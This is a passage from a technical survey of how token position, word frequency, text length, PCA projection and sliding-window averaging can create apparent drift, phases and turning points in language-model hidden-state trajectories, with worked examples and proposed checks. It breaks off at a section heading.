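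Word frequency separates hidden states in multilingual BERT even though the model has no outlier dimensions. Rajaee and Pilehvar plotted its hidden states for words in English, Spanish and Arabic, and words of similar frequency formed clusters in all three languages. Rare words lay near the origin and common words further out, the reverse of English BERT. Removing outlier dimensions may therefore leave the effect of frequency in place, and because the pattern differs between models, a correction estimated on one may not suit another.

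Hämmerl and colleagues provide indirect evidence by comparing languages. In multilingual BERT, the average cosine similarity between sentences was 0.49 for English and 0.69 for Swahili, and it tended to be higher for languages with less training data. They consider this consistent with a frequency effect, but similarity doesn't strictly follow the amount of training data, and differences in script and data quality could contribute.

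### Correcting for frequency

One correction is to compare only tokens of similar frequency, or only occurrences of the same token. Comparing commas with commas, for example, holds the current token's frequency fixed without altering any hidden state. But the most common tokens are mostly function words and punctuation, while names and technical terms are rare, so a comparison within one frequency band covers only some kinds of words. The result may not apply to the rest of the text. Matching the current token's frequency also doesn't control for the next token's, since a comma can come before a common word like "and" or a rare one like "lentils".

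Another approach is to residualise each coordinate on log frequency. The researcher fits a line that predicts the coordinate from log frequency, then keeps the difference between the actual and predicted values. This uses all the tokens but can remove information about word class. Suppose every function word has a log₁₀ frequency of −2 and every noun −5, and a coordinate is 0 for function words and 1 for nouns. The line fits perfectly, so subtracting it erases the distinction between nouns and function words, even if frequency did not cause it.

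Including word class in the regression helps because the frequency slope then comes from differences within each class. But frequency also correlates with meaning within a class. "Bouillabaisse" is rarer than "soup" partly because it is more specific, so correcting for frequency could weaken a real change from general to technical content. *PromptBERT* (2022) found that BERT's embeddings also cluster by capitalization and by whether a token is a word fragment, and both are likely to correlate with frequency.

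A regression on the current token's frequency removes only shifts in the average hidden state, so it would leave the larger spread that Zhou and colleagues found for common words. It also doesn't account for the next token's frequency, which needs its own predictor. One option is the average log frequency of the possible next tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities. Because this predictor depends on the model's output, subtracting its effect can also remove information about the model's next-token prediction.

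The frequency counts should come from text as similar as possible to the model's training data. When Kobayashi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on abstracts of machine learning papers, the correlation between the model's frequency direction and word counts in those abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62. Counts from general web text would fit the fine-tuned model less well.

The third correction removes dominant directions. The all-but-the-top method, as summarised in *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), subtracts the average vector and then removes the first few principal components, on the theory that they encode frequency more than meaning. Rajaee and Pilehvar divided the hidden states into clusters and then removed each cluster's dominant directions. The rank correlation (times 100) with human ratings of English sentence similarity rose from 60.8 to 72.0. For Arabic it rose from 51.8 to 64.3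 with directions estimated on Arabic, but only to 52.8 with directions estimated on English.

Such gains don't prove that the method removed only the effects of frequency. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) says that the dominant directions correspond only partly to frequency. Some may represent position in a model like GPT-2, and others may hold useful meaning. When Hämmerl and colleagues applied the same method to a model already trained to compare sentences, its correlation with human ratings fell from 0.77 to 0.72 for Arabic–English pairs and from 0.76 to 0.72 for Turkish–English pairs.

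Choosing a direction to remove because it tracks frequency is safer than choosing one because it has high variance. Kobayashi and colleagues removed only the direction of β from BERT-base's output embeddings, which lowered their average cosine from 0.15 to 0.09. Before removing a direction that tracks frequency, a researcher should still check how strongly it correlates with position and word class.

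## How position and frequency produce apparent drift and phases

Token position increases steadily through a text, so it can make hidden states drift even when the content stays the same. Word frequency can shift the average hidden state suddenly when the kind of writing changes. A study that looks for drift or phases can pick up either effect.

### Drift without a change of content

As an illustration, suppose a text's content contributes the same vector, of length C, to every hidden state. Position contributes a vector of length P at right angles to the content, and this vector turns steadily through half a circle between the first token and the last. Once it has turned through an angle θ, the cosine similarity between the current hidden state and the first one is

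(C² + P² cos θ) / (C² + P²)

The content adds C² to the dot product at every token. Position adds P² cos θ, which falls from P² to −P².

| Point in the text | θ | Similarity if P = C | Similarity if P = 0.2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| One quarter | 45° | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Halfway | 90° | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Three quarters | 135° | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| End | 180° | 0 | 0.92 |

When P = C, the last hidden state is at right angles to the first, although the content never changed. The lowest similarity is 1 − 2s, where s is position's share of the squared length. When P = 0.2C, s is only about 4%, so the similarity falls only to about 0.92 and the same turn is barely visible. In Song and Zhong's figures for the sixth layer of Llama 2, position accounts for 2% or less of the variance, so the similarity would fall no lower than about 0.96 after subtracting the overall mean.

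Even when position's share is small, it can strongly affect a study that subtracts each text's own average. In this example, the subtraction leaves only the position part, so the cosine between the first and last hidden states is −0.42 whether P equals C or a hundredth of C. In a real text, some changing content would also remain, so the drop would be smaller.

Token-to-token variation doesn't hide the drift either. Suppose each token adds its own vector of length N, at right angles to everything else. This adds N² to the denominator for every token after the first, which scales the curve down without changing its shape. With N = P = C, similarity drops to about 0.67 at the second token and then declines smoothly to 0.

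### How a smooth path becomes phases

Common clustering methods such as k-means return as many groups as the researcher asks for, even if the data have no distinct groups. K-means assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. On the half circle from a 900-token text, k-means with three clusters produces three equal arcs, with boundaries at tokens 300 and 600.

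These clusters account for 85% of the variance in the position part, compared with 68% for two clusters and 92% for four. The points are evenly spaced along a curve, so the high percentages are not evidence of distinct groups.

Every text in this example has the same position path, so the boundaries fall at tokens 300 and 600 in all of them. On a plot coloured by cluster, each text would pass through the same three unbroken phases in the same order. With real texts, this pattern is clearest after subtracting each text's average. Otherwise, clusters from a varied collection are more likely to follow topic, because differences between texts can easily exceed differences between positions.

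Naming such phases can make them more convincing. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* lists setting up the problem, manipulating symbols, checking results and composing the answer as possible phases of mathematical work. To score how well the clusters capture these phases, one language model describes the course of the solution from its text, and another describes it from the sequence of cluster codes alone. Because most solutions begin with the set-up and end with the answer, the second description could be fairly accurate even if the codes recorded only position.

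Regime-switching models add a rule for moving between groups. In a hidden Markov model, each step belongs to one of K unobserved regimes. Each regime has its own distribution of measurements, and a table gives the probability of moving between each pair of regimes. If each regime has a fixed average, three regimes would again divide the half circle at about tokens 300 and 600. Each would last 300 tokens, so the estimated probability of staying in the same regime would be about 0.997. Any slow, smooth path would produce a similarly high probability, so this result does not by itself show that there is a persistent internal state.

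A switching linear dynamical system is less prone to this error. Each of its regimes has a linear rule that predicts the next hidden state from the current one, and a single rule can reproduce a steady rotation exactly. Extra regimes improve the fit when the rotation speed changes. Suppose the position component of the hidden state rotates by 1° per token for the first 60 tokens and by 0.1° per token afterwards, roughly as in models whose position means change fastest near the start. Two rules then fit much better than one, and the switch comes at token 60 in every text.

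Researchers often choose the number of regimes with the Akaike or Bayesian information criterion (AIC or BIC). Both favour a close fit and penalise extra parameters, BIC usually more heavily. Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017), in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, tested these criteria on simulated animal movements with two true regimes, one for resting or foraging and one for travelling. They generated 100 data sets of 5,000 observations for each scenario.

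When the fitted model matched the simulation, BIC selected two regimes every time. When the average step length within each regime changed over time and the fitted model ignored this, BIC selected three regimes in 95% of runs. It also selected three in 84% of runs when the chance of switching depended on the time of day. The extra regime captured structure that the model could not otherwise represent. Adding extreme values to only 0.5% of the observations led BIC to select three regimes in 70% of runs, so a model could plausibly assign a separate regime to the oversized hidden state of a first token.

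*Improved order selection method for hidden Markov models* (2024) shows the same problem in simulations with three true regimes. When the fitted model ignored variation in the switching probabilities, BIC selected four regimes in 84% of trials, while another criterion, DPMLE, selected three in 99% of them. A better criterion can therefore help, but it doesn't add position to the model. If a regime's average changes with position, modeling that change before choosing K is the more direct remedy.

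Phases may still be real when their boundaries fall at similar positions. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes described by 1,024 image captions. At each of 128 generated positions, they compared the similarities between the model's hidden states for different captions with the similarities between an image model's representations of the matching pictures. Agreement between the two sets of similarities changed as the output moved from a generic preamble to repetition of the prompt, then to recall and finally to a description of the scene.

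These phases come at similar positions because the prompt leads the model to organise its answers in a similar way. The position mean is unlikely to explain the changes in agreement, because all 1,024 hidden states in each comparison have the same position and the measure centres the similarities, which largely removes anything the states share. The text also changes at the same points, so the phases here reflect real changes in the output.

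### Changes in the mix of tokens

Researchers often average hidden states over a window of consecutive tokens to reduce noise. This makes the effects of word frequency easier to see, much as averaging over texts does for position. Suppose common tokens average 1 on some coordinate and rare tokens average −1. A window of ordinary prose with 70% common tokens then averages 0.4, while a list of names with 30% common tokens averages −0.4.

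If individual tokens vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 3, the difference of 0.8 is hard to see from one token to the next. But an average over 100 independent tokens has a standard deviation of only about 0.3, so the shift stands out. Averaging over a window also makes a sudden change in the text look like gradual drift. If the list of names starts at token 500, a 100-token window takes in the new tokens one at a time, and its average falls gradually from 0.4 to −0.4 over the next 100 tokens.

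Equations and code can have similar effects because they replace much of the ordinary vocabulary with digits, operators, brackets and variable names. Some of these tokens are common in code but rare in prose, so the measured change in frequency depends on the corpus used for the counts. In the last layer, the hidden states in a window of names may also shift because the model is predicting rare word fragments.

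The spread of hidden states can change along with their average. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) compared the five most frequent tokens in Pythia-410M with the five least frequent, and found that the frequent tokens' embeddings stayed in a smaller region during training. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite in BERT's upper layers, where common words varied more with context. The direction of the effect therefore depends on the model and on what the researcher measures.

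Frequent tokens can also dominate estimates of how many dimensions the hidden states occupy. To avoid this, *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) divides the vocabulary into three frequency bands, each covering about a third of all token occurrences, and measures each band separately. The same division could show whether an apparent phase occurs within each band or only when the bands are combined.

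A window average can be a good way to find where a text moves from prose to equations, but that shift is not separate evidence that the model has changed how it reasons. A model that copies an equation from the prompt produces the same mix of tokens as one that derives it. A solution can also move from calculating to checking while its mix of words and symbols stays much the same.

*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) uses classifiers to test how well signals simpler than hidden states can identify eight kinds of reasoning operation in the output of Qwen3-8B. On the stricter of its two scores, a classifier got 0.28 from position alone, 0.55 from the words alone and 0.74 from hidden states. The paper also repeats the analysis on passages in which 50–75% of the tokens are digits or mathematical symbols, which keeps the mix of tokens roughly constant.

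Repetition can make a trajectory look trapped simply because the text keeps returning to the same few words. When a model gets stuck repeating a ten-token phrase, every long window contains nearly the same mix of tokens, so the window average moves towards the average for those ten tokens and stays there. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (2026) associates such repetition with a geometric collapse of the trajectory, and some of that collapse must come from the shrinking variety of tokens.

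A change before the repetition starts would be better evidence of an internal cause. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) found that hidden states moved into a region associated with repetition and stayed there. In several examples, the movement began during the first occurrence of the phrase that was later repeated. But the first occurrence contains the same tokens as the later ones, so token identity and frequency could still account for the early movement. This could be tested by comparing the same phrase in similar texts where the model doesn't start looping. If the hidden states moved into the region only before a loop, the mix of tokens couldn't explain the movement.

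### Position or accumulated context?

The number of dimensions that hidden states occupy can also change with position. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, measured this in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on a broad collection of text. At each position they took hidden states from many texts, scaled them to length 1 and computed

dimension = 1 / (average squared cosine between hidden states from different texts)

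If the hidden states are spread evenly over 20 perpendicular directions, the average squared cosine is 1/20 and the dimension is 20. If they all point the same way, the dimension is 1. In both models, the dimension rose steadily with position.

Lubana and colleagues also measured how similar each token's hidden state is to those of the tokens 5 to 20 places earlier. This similarity, which they call autocorrelation, differed between early and late parts of the text. They conclude that hidden states are non-stationary, meaning that their statistical properties change through a text. This is a problem for methods that treat every token's hidden state as a draw from one fixed distribution.

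They constructed stationary surrogates for comparison. For the dimension measure, they shuffled the positions of the hidden states within each text, so every position held a random mixture of early and late hidden states and the dimension stayed nearly constant. For autocorrelation, they replaced all similarities at a given distance with their average, which made the surrogate exactly the same throughout the text.

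Both surrogates produce flat curves by construction. Their contrast with the real curves shows that hidden states depend on where they occur in a text. It doesn't show whether this comes from position itself or from accumulated context, because shuffling breaks the link with both. A later token also follows more text, which may have introduced people, events and topics.

A simple model shows why the dimension curve can't separate these explanations. Suppose a fraction s of each hidden state's squared length is identical in every text at that position, and the rest is spread evenly over 100 other directions. The average squared cosine is then

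s² + (1 − s)² / 100

With s = 0.5, the dimension is about 4. With s = 0.2, it is about 22, although the part that differs between texts occupies 100 directions in both cases. The shared part includes the overall mean and the position mean, so the dimension would rise if the position signal weakened at later positions or if each text's own content contributed more. At the first position, a start marker that is the same in every text makes the dimension 1.

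Autocorrelation is ambiguous in the same way. Averaging over a growing past makes the hidden states of neighbouring tokens more similar as the text gets longer, whatever the tokens mean. But autocorrelation may also rise because later parts of the text stay on one subject for longer.

A third measurement is clearer evidence for the role of context. Lubana and colleagues reconstructed hidden states as weighted sums of the hidden states before them, and the previous 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance. They calculated this variance across texts at the same position, so a position mean shared by all the texts does not contribute to it. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, 500 random directions would capture about 22% of the variance, but the variance explained beyond that is good evidence that hidden states retain information specific to their own text.

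Lubana and colleagues then trained a method that splits each hidden state into a part predictable from the context and a part that is new. They tested it on 50 synthetic stories with clear changes of event. The predictable parts were much more similar for two tokens from the same event than for two tokens from different events.

Distance could explain some of this gap, because tokens from the same event are also closer together. In a 150-token story with three equal events, two tokens from the same event are about 17 tokens apart on average, and two from different events about 67. If the similarities came only from a position vector turning steadily through half a circle over the story, they would average 0.91 within events and 0.15 between them. But similarity would then fall gradually with distance. The similarity maps in *Priors in Time* show blocks that seem to match the events, which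 position alone wouldn't produce. Comparing equally distant pairs within events and across boundaries would measure the effect of the events more directly.

### Four fitted regimes of reasoning

In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) fitted regimes to text in which language models reason step by step. They collected about 9,800 trajectories from eight models, including Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, on benchmarks of mathematics, common sense and factual questions. From each text they kept only the final layer's hidden state at each sentence boundary. This gave about 40,000 moves from one sentence to the next, about four per trajectory.

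Carson and Reisizadeh used PCA to reduce the hidden states to 40 dimensions, which kept about half of the variance. A single linear rule predicted the next sentence's hidden state with an R² of 0.51, where 1 would be perfect. The prediction errors formed several clusters. The researchers fitted a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to these errors, using AIC and BIC to choose four components. They interpret the components as four phases of reasoning: systematic decomposition, answer synthesis, exploration and failure loops.

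A switching linear dynamical system with four regimes raised the R² to 0.68 on trajectories it had not seen. A separate table gives 0.74 for the full model and 0.58 for a version with one regime and the same 40 dimensions. This comparison better isolates the contribution of the regimes, because the two versions differ only in their number of regimes.

The gain may be overstated. To predict the next hidden state, the model needs the probability that the trajectory is currently in each regime. Carson and Reisizadeh define these probabilities using only the hidden states so far, but they compute them with the forward-backward algorithm, which normally also uses later hidden states. If it did so here, the model had information about the next hidden state when predicting it.

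Even if the gain is accurate, it shows only that four rules predict better than one, not what the rules represent. Carson and Reisizadeh report no control for position or token type. With about five sentences per trajectory, sentence number alone could separate the data into a few groups, because the first move always starts near the beginning of the answer and the last usually leads to its conclusion.

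Token type could matter even more, because every hidden state is taken from the final layer at a sentence boundary. Sentences can end in full stops, question marks, colons or line breaks, which have different hidden states. The final layer also reflects the next token, so the hidden state at a boundary before "So" will differ from one before a digit or the end of the answer. A small set of typical endings and openings could therefore produce distinct clumps of prediction errors even if the reasoning had no phases.

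Their method for choosing four regimes can't rule this out. The mixture model ignores the order of the sentences, so it can't distinguish phases from other kinds of group. Its components are bell-shaped, so it may need several to fit one irregular group. In the simulations by Pohle and colleagues, BIC selected an extra regime in every run when one regime had a heavy-tailed distribution that the model couldn't match. If the fit pooled the eight models or the benchmarks, differences between them could add further groups.

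Rules fitted to one task also worked on others. For Llama 2 70B, rules fitted to school maths problems gave an R² of 0.73 on more maths and 0.65 on questions that require common-sense strategies. The tasks share sentence order and punctuation, which could explain the transfer as well as general phases of reasoning could.

A second experiment provides stronger evidence. Carson and Reisizadeh produced about 3,000 trajectories of around 50 steps, some with neutral questions and some with misleading prompts inserted at chosen steps. At every step, they separately asked the language model whether a false claim was true. A model with three regimes predicted with 88% accuracy whether Llama 2 70B would end up accepting the claim, compared with 55% for a linear model. Position can't explain differences between the neutral and misleading versions at the same step. Their wording still differs, but the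 answers to the separate question show that the language model's stated belief changed too.

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) extended this approach by comparing base models with versions fine-tuned for reasoning, in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*. They also took one hidden state per sentence, but used mainly middle layers and added several controls. For Qwen2.5-14B, they allowed five regimes in each version. On maths problems that both versions solved, a regime lasted an average of 2.9 sentences in the base model and 8.7 in the fine-tuned one.

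In one control, shuffling the sentences within each trajectory cut the average regime length from 8.0 sentences to 3.0 for the fine-tuned Qwen model on school maths problems. The switching model then predicted worse than a single linear rule. The regimes therefore depend on sentence order. But shuffling would also disrupt a smooth path produced by position, because it scatters early and late hidden states throughout the trajectory.

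Harrasse and colleagues also tested whether the learned compression they applied before fitting the regimes had created the persistence. They had trained it to place neighbouring sentences close together, which could make regimes persist by itself. When they retrained it on random pairs of sentences from the same solution, the base Qwen model's probability of staying in a regime fell from 0.74 to 0.50 on school maths problems, while the fine-tuned model's fell only from 0.82 to 0.76. The compression had therefore created some of the persistence, but it doesn't explain the difference between the models.

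Solution length might explain why the fitted transitions differ between base models and their fine-tuned versions. If five regimes simply divide each solution into five equal consecutive stretches, each regime lasts 3 sentences in a 15-sentence solution and 9 in a 45-sentence one. Models fine-tuned for reasoning often write longer solutions, and none of the controls matches the two versions for length. Harrasse and colleagues also steered base models towards the transitions fitted to the fine-tuned ones, which improved performance on problems that the base models had consistently failed. This suggests the fitted dynamics contain something useful for solving problems, even if position or length determines where some regimes begin and end.

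## Why projections turn gradual change into arcs and turning points

Plots can suggest phases even when nobody has run a clustering method. Researchers often use PCA to plot a trajectory in two dimensions, and the plot may show a clean arc that moves in one direction, turns and comes back. PCA produces the same arc for a path made entirely of random steps, so the turn alone doesn't show that the model changed what it was doing.

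### The arc in a random walk

A random walk adds an independent random step to its current location each time. In a space with many dimensions, independent steps are nearly at right angles to one another. A miniature version with three steps therefore goes through

(0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1)

This path never turns back, and the squared distance between any two points equals the number of steps between them. PCA gives the points these coordinates:

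| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | −0.85 | −0.35 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Component 2 | −0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | −0.35 |

Component 1 rises along the whole path. Component 2 rises and then falls, because it is proportional to the first coordinate minus the third. That difference is 1 for points between the first and last steps and 0 at both ends, so component 2 separates the middle of the path from its ends.

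Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derived the general result for a long walk of n steps in a space with far more than n dimensions. At step t, component k is proportional to

(1/k) · cos(πkt/n)

and its share of the variance is 6/(π²k²). The first three components therefore account for about 61%, 15% and 7%. A simulation with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these formulas closely. The steps don't have to follow a bell curve, but they must average zero and vary in many more directions than there are steps.

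The arc follows from the first two components. Write θ for πt/n, and choose the scale so that x = cos θ and y = ½ cos 2θ. Since cos 2θ = 2 cos² θ − 1,

y = x² − ½

This is a parabola with its turning point at x = 0, which the walk reaches at t = n/2. In a 900-token text, the turn would come at token 450 even if nothing happened there. The third component turns at tokens 300 and 600, where k-means also cut the half circle into three phases.

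A trajectory can also look as if it has only a few dimensions when each of its steps went in a new direction, because two components capture 76% of the variance and twelve capture 95%. Moore and Ahmed (2017), in *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional*, found that the first component's share also averages about 60% in walks with few dimensions, although it varies more from one walk to the next. They were studying flu viruses, whose evolution other researchers had mapped in two dimensions, and found that simulated walks in 100 dimensions fitted a two-dimensional map as well as they fitted maps with more dimensions.

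The blog post *the purposeful drunkard* warns interpretability researchers about the same effect. In its plots, a random walk in 5 dimensions still wanders, but one in 500 dimensions traces a smooth arc. The post reports similar curves in plots of a network's activations from layer to layer. People had interpreted these curves as two behaviours, one that grows with depth and another that peaks midway and fades.

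A process that isn't purely random can also produce an arc. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein plotted the weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier, through the middle of its training. The plots strongly resembled those of a random walk, even though the network was learning to classify images. An arc is therefore poor evidence of a turning point, but it doesn't show that the process was random.

### Phantom oscillations

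PCA can also produce waves from data with no random steps. Shinn (2023) called these waves "phantom oscillations". *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) explains that the waves arise when signals are smooth, or when brief signals occur at slightly different times.

In a smooth sequence, neighbouring points are similar and distant ones less so. A slow wave describes this pattern efficiently because it gives neighbours almost the same value. The first PCA component therefore tends to be the slowest wave, and later components tend to be faster ones.

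Differences in timing work in another way. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state rises briefly when a model begins its final answer, and the answer starts a few tokens earlier in some texts than in others. If f(t) is the usual curve and δ is the delay in one text, then for small delays

f(t − δ) ≈ f(t) − δ · f′(t)

The texts share f(t), so they differ mainly in how much of the slope f′(t) they contain. PCA on the whole curves, with one curve per text, therefore gives a first component shaped like f′(t), which is positive while the coordinate rises and negative while it falls. This component looks like one cycle of an oscillation, although the coordinate in each text only rises once and returns to its starting value.

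Smoothness could also explain much of the spiral shape in plots of position means. Three components capture 90% of the variance in GPT-2's position embeddings, which is not far above the 83% expected for a random walk. Stronger evidence of a true helix would be two components with similar variance that follow waves of the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart. In a random walk, every component has a different frequency, and the second has only a quarter of the first one's variance.

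### How smooth are hidden states?

A trajectory from token to token is not a running sum like a random walk, because each new token brings its own embedding and neighbouring hidden states can be far apart. A more suitable model lets each point keep only part of the previous one:

xₜ = (1 − α) · xₜ₋₁ + random step

Here the correlation between points d steps apart is (1 − α)ᵈ, so most of the correlation is gone after roughly 1/α steps. With α = 0 the path is a random walk, and with α = 1 all the points are independent.

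Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps of this process with different values of α. When the memory lasted about 10,000 steps, the plots were almost identical to those of a random walk. They deviated visibly once the memory was down to 1,000 steps, and with a memory of 10 steps the arcs were unrecognisable. A clear arc across a whole text therefore requires hidden states that stay correlated over much of the text.

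A preliminary experiment from 2026 measured this kind of memory at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 5,000 web documents of 1,024 tokens each. A direction's persistence was the number of tokens over which the hidden states' values along it stayed correlated within a document. The experiment covered 256 PCA directions, 512 random directions and 256 directions chosen because they changed slowly.

At least 90% of both the PCA directions and the random directions had a persistence of no more than about one token. Among the directions selected for slowness, the 90th percentile of persistence was 17 tokens. About 31 directions accounted for about 80% of the persistence above the level typical of random directions. They overlapped little with the leading PCA directions, with only about 9% of their squared length in the space spanned by the first 31 components.

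A plot of these hidden states on most pairs of leading components would therefore show scattered points rather than an arc. The first component may be an exception, because it is also one of the 31 slow directions. PCA fitted to a single document might rank the directions differently, since differences between documents would no longer contribute to the variance.

Few of the 31 slow directions are slow enough to produce an arc across a whole document. Random mixtures of all 31 had a median persistence of 25 tokens, about a fortieth of the document's length. Mixtures of the slowest two reached 298 tokens, and the slowest direction alone reached 492.

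Shuffling the token positions within each document cut the 90th percentile from 17 tokens to 1, so the persistence depends on the order of the tokens and not just on which tokens a document contains. But the analysis subtracted only the overall average and each document's average, which left the position means in the data. A coordinate that rose steadily with position would also stay correlated for hundreds of tokens, and shuffling would destroy that correlation. Shuffling would also scatter a list of names or a block of code, so the result doesn't rule out local changes in word frequency as the cause.

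Position probably doesn't explain all of the persistence. In an informal look at example passages, the slow directions mostly followed a document's style, subject area and formatting, including website boilerplate, which differ between documents at the same position. Repeating the measurement after subtracting the mean hidden state at each position would show how much of the persistence remains.

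Removing the leading PCA components to get rid of any slow changes caused by position could also erase lasting information about the document. In the Gemma experiment, removing these components eliminated almost all the persistence in a separate set of slow directions, as did removing the slow directions themselves. This is probably because each slow direction combines many components that change quickly on their own but remain correlated with one another across tokens.

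### How sliding windows create smoothness

Averaging hidden states over a sliding window can reveal slowly changing directions that are invisible in a plot of single tokens. Suppose directions that hardly change within a window hold 5% of the variance, and the rest of the variance is independent from token to token. In averages over 50 tokens, the share held by the slow directions rises to about 72%.

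Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, show how strongly windows can change a curve. They ran a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, from pairs of almost identical starting points and measured the distance between the two runs' hidden states. Without a window, the distance fluctuated sharply from token to token. As the window grew, the curve became smoother and showed a more coherent upward trend.

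Jaca and colleagues take this to mean that one token's hidden state is only part of the model's state, which is spread over the whole context. That is plausible, because the model's next prediction can draw on all the earlier tokens. However, a smooth curve can misrepresent how the runs separate. In about 90% of pairs, both runs produced the same tokens until one token differed, and then the distance jumped. The separation looked more gradual when the researchers measured the distance between sentence embeddings, which summarise many tokens at once. Their curves show distances between runs, but a window would smooth the path in a PCA plot in the same way.

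Overlapping windows can even create an arc from hidden states with no memory at all. Two consecutive windows of w tokens have w − 1 tokens in common. If the hidden states are independent, the correlation between the averages of two windows that start d tokens apart is

1 − d/w

until the windows no longer overlap. The squared distance between the averages is then proportional to d, exactly as in a random walk. The result of PCA depends only on the distances between points, so it can't distinguish the two.

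For example, a 200-token text has 101 overlapping windows of 100 tokens. If the hidden states were independent of one another in a high-dimensional space, the window averages would form the random-walk parabola, with the usual 61% and 15% of the variance in the first two components. The parabola would turn at the window covering tokens 51 to 150, where a researcher might mistakenly look for an event.

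The effect weakens as the text gets longer relative to the window. With 1,000 tokens and the same 100-token window, the first component's share would fall to roughly a tenth, and the next few components would have only slightly smaller shares. Jaca and colleagues used 16-token windows to estimate how fast runs diverge. Windows that short would add little large-scale curvature to a response of a thousand tokens or more.

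Windows that don't overlap avoid the artificial correlation because each token contributes to only one average. But they leave far fewer points to plot, and they still reduce the token-to-token variation that would otherwise hide a slow change in position. Attention can also smooth a trajectory before any averaging, because neighbouring tokens attend to nearly the same earlier tokens.

A related problem occurs in time series clustering. *On the clustering behavior of sliding windows* (2025) examines windows that keep their individual values instead of averaging them. For some combinations of window size and series length, one can predict how the windows will cluster without seeing the data. The paper also explains why the cluster averages in an earlier experiment by Keogh and Lin were sine waves.

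### Checking a turning point

Changing where the analysed text ends is a quick way to check whether a turning point is real. In a random walk, the turning point always falls halfway through the points given to PCA. If a 900-token text appears to turn at token 450 and the arc is an artefact, running PCA on only the first 600 tokens should move the turn to about token 300. A real change should stay at token 450, although it may be harder to see in the shorter text.

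Another check is to fit PCA on one part of the data and project a different part onto the same components. Moore and Ahmed did this with simulated walks in 100 dimensions. When they projected the second half of a walk onto the components from the first half, the first component lost most of its dominance. The check worked better when they cut the second half into pieces of 25 steps and averaged the variances measured within each piece. They could then distinguish a walk that moved equally in all 100 dimensions from one that moved ten times as far in 14 of them.

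For hidden states, a researcher could fit the components on one set of texts and project a second set onto them. An arc that comes from each text's own random variation should largely disappear, because the second set varies in different directions. But an arc caused by position would reappear, because all the texts have the same position means. This test can also miss a real change that happens in only one text.

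Simulated random paths show how much structure to expect by default. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a study of token compression, made random versions of real paths by keeping the sizes of the jumps, shuffling their order and giving each jump a random direction. It counted the components needed to capture 99% of the variance in each path. For a model with 135 million parameters, the real paths needed 13.1 components on average and the random ones 14.7, so much of the real paths' apparent simplicity could come from the geometry of random walks. But with Llama 3.1 8B, the real paths needed 82.8 components and the random ones 51.3.

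A random walk with matching jump sizes is a less suitable comparison for hidden states, because hidden states don't accumulate from token to token. After 400 random jumps of equal length, a walk is typically about 20 jump lengths from its start, but hidden states 400 tokens apart may be hardly farther from each other than neighbouring ones. A fairer comparison would use random sequences with the same correlation as the real hidden states at every token distance, and put them through the same window.

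Shuffled hidden states are a weaker baseline because shuffling removes all smoothness, so almost any gradual change will look significant against them. But random sequences that match the smoothness still can't separate the effect of position from that of content, because position contributes to the correlations they copy. A real path that looks no different from these sequences may still reflect a meaningful process, as the ResNet-50 plots did.

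The most convincing check is a second measurement that doesn't depend on the projection. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used one in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, a study of small transformers during training. Some of the models first approached a general solution and later specialised in the tasks they had seen, and their paths turned on the PCA plot. Random walks also produce such turns, so Carroll and colleagues treated theirs as meaningful only because they coincided with each model's lowest error on unfamiliar tasks, which came at about step 2,600 in one model and step 14,700 in another, out of 150,000.

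Their paths run through training steps, but the same approach works for tokens. One option is to compare distances between the hidden states before projection. If a 900-token text really changes at token 450, the hidden states at tokens 400 and 500 should be farther apart than those at 300 and 400 or at 500 and 600. In a random walk, all three distances would be about the same. Averaging over many such pairs would reduce the effect of individual words. This test can mislead near the start of a text, where the mean hidden state at each position often changes fastest.

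Jaca and colleagues also used the original distances to make a recurrence plot, which marks every pair of tokens whose hidden states are close together. If the hidden states changed at a constant rate, the plot would show an even band along the diagonal. In the final layer they found blocks instead, which means that the hidden states stayed in one region for a while and then moved abruptly to another. These moves often coincided with a change of subject in the generated text. The text provides a second source of evidence, because a reader can find the change of subject without knowing where the blocks begin.

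More flexible methods than PCA still need such checks. Dyer and Kording point to jPCA, which was designed to find rotations in brain activity but can show apparent rotations even when the data contain none.

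## How text length alters measures of a path's shape

Researchers also summarize a trajectory's shape with a single number, such as a measure of how directly it runs from start to end. They compare that number between easy and hard problems, or between correct and incorrect answers. The texts being compared usually differ in length, and length alone can change the number.

Text length is a separate problem from token position, and correcting for position doesn't solve it. Subtracting the position means removes the path that all texts share, but the rest of each hidden state still varies from token to token, and a text of 4,000 tokens accumulates more of that variation than one of 1,000. Stretching all texts to a common scale doesn't solve the problem either. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (Furuya and Tanimura, 2026) plots correct and incorrect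 solutions on such a scale, where halfway can mean token 500 in one solution and token 2,000 in another.

### Directness and two baselines

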